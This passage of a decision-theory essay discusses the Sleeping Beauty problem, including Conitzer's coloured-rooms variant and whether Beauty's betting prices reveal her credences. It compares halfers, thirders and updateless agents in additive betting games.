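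In Conitzer's coloured rooms, everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in "opposite" is 2/3, so an observer can work out ck from her price. If the most she will pay for a $1 ticket is 67 cents, ck is 0, and if it is 80 cents, ck is 1. The observer could then put that value into the formula for the ordinary experiment and solve for x. A Beauty who quotes 80 cents in the coloured rooms and 33 cents in the ordinary experiment would be an evidential halfer. This assumes that she treats a waking in a different room the same way as one she can't tell apart from her own.

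Conitzer suggests making k zero instead. His Beauty gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the very near future, so in an additive game she has no reason to think about her other wakings. Her choices should then match her credences. He adds that under assumptions this extreme, we may learn nothing from her choices that we couldn't learn by arguing about her credences directly. A further difficulty is that an observer would have to know which of Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness she had.

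No additive game can distinguish a causal thirder from an updateless agent that adds up its gains. Both choose the policy with the highest ex ante value, the thirder by Conitzer's theorem and the updateless agent by design. Three Awakenings could distinguish them, since a causal thirder may press Right every day while an updateless agent wouldn't. But if the observer discovers that Beauty is updateless, the observer still can't tell from her bets what she believes when she wakes. She acts on her Sunday credences, so she would bet the same way whether she was a halfer, a thirder, or had no opinion about the coin.
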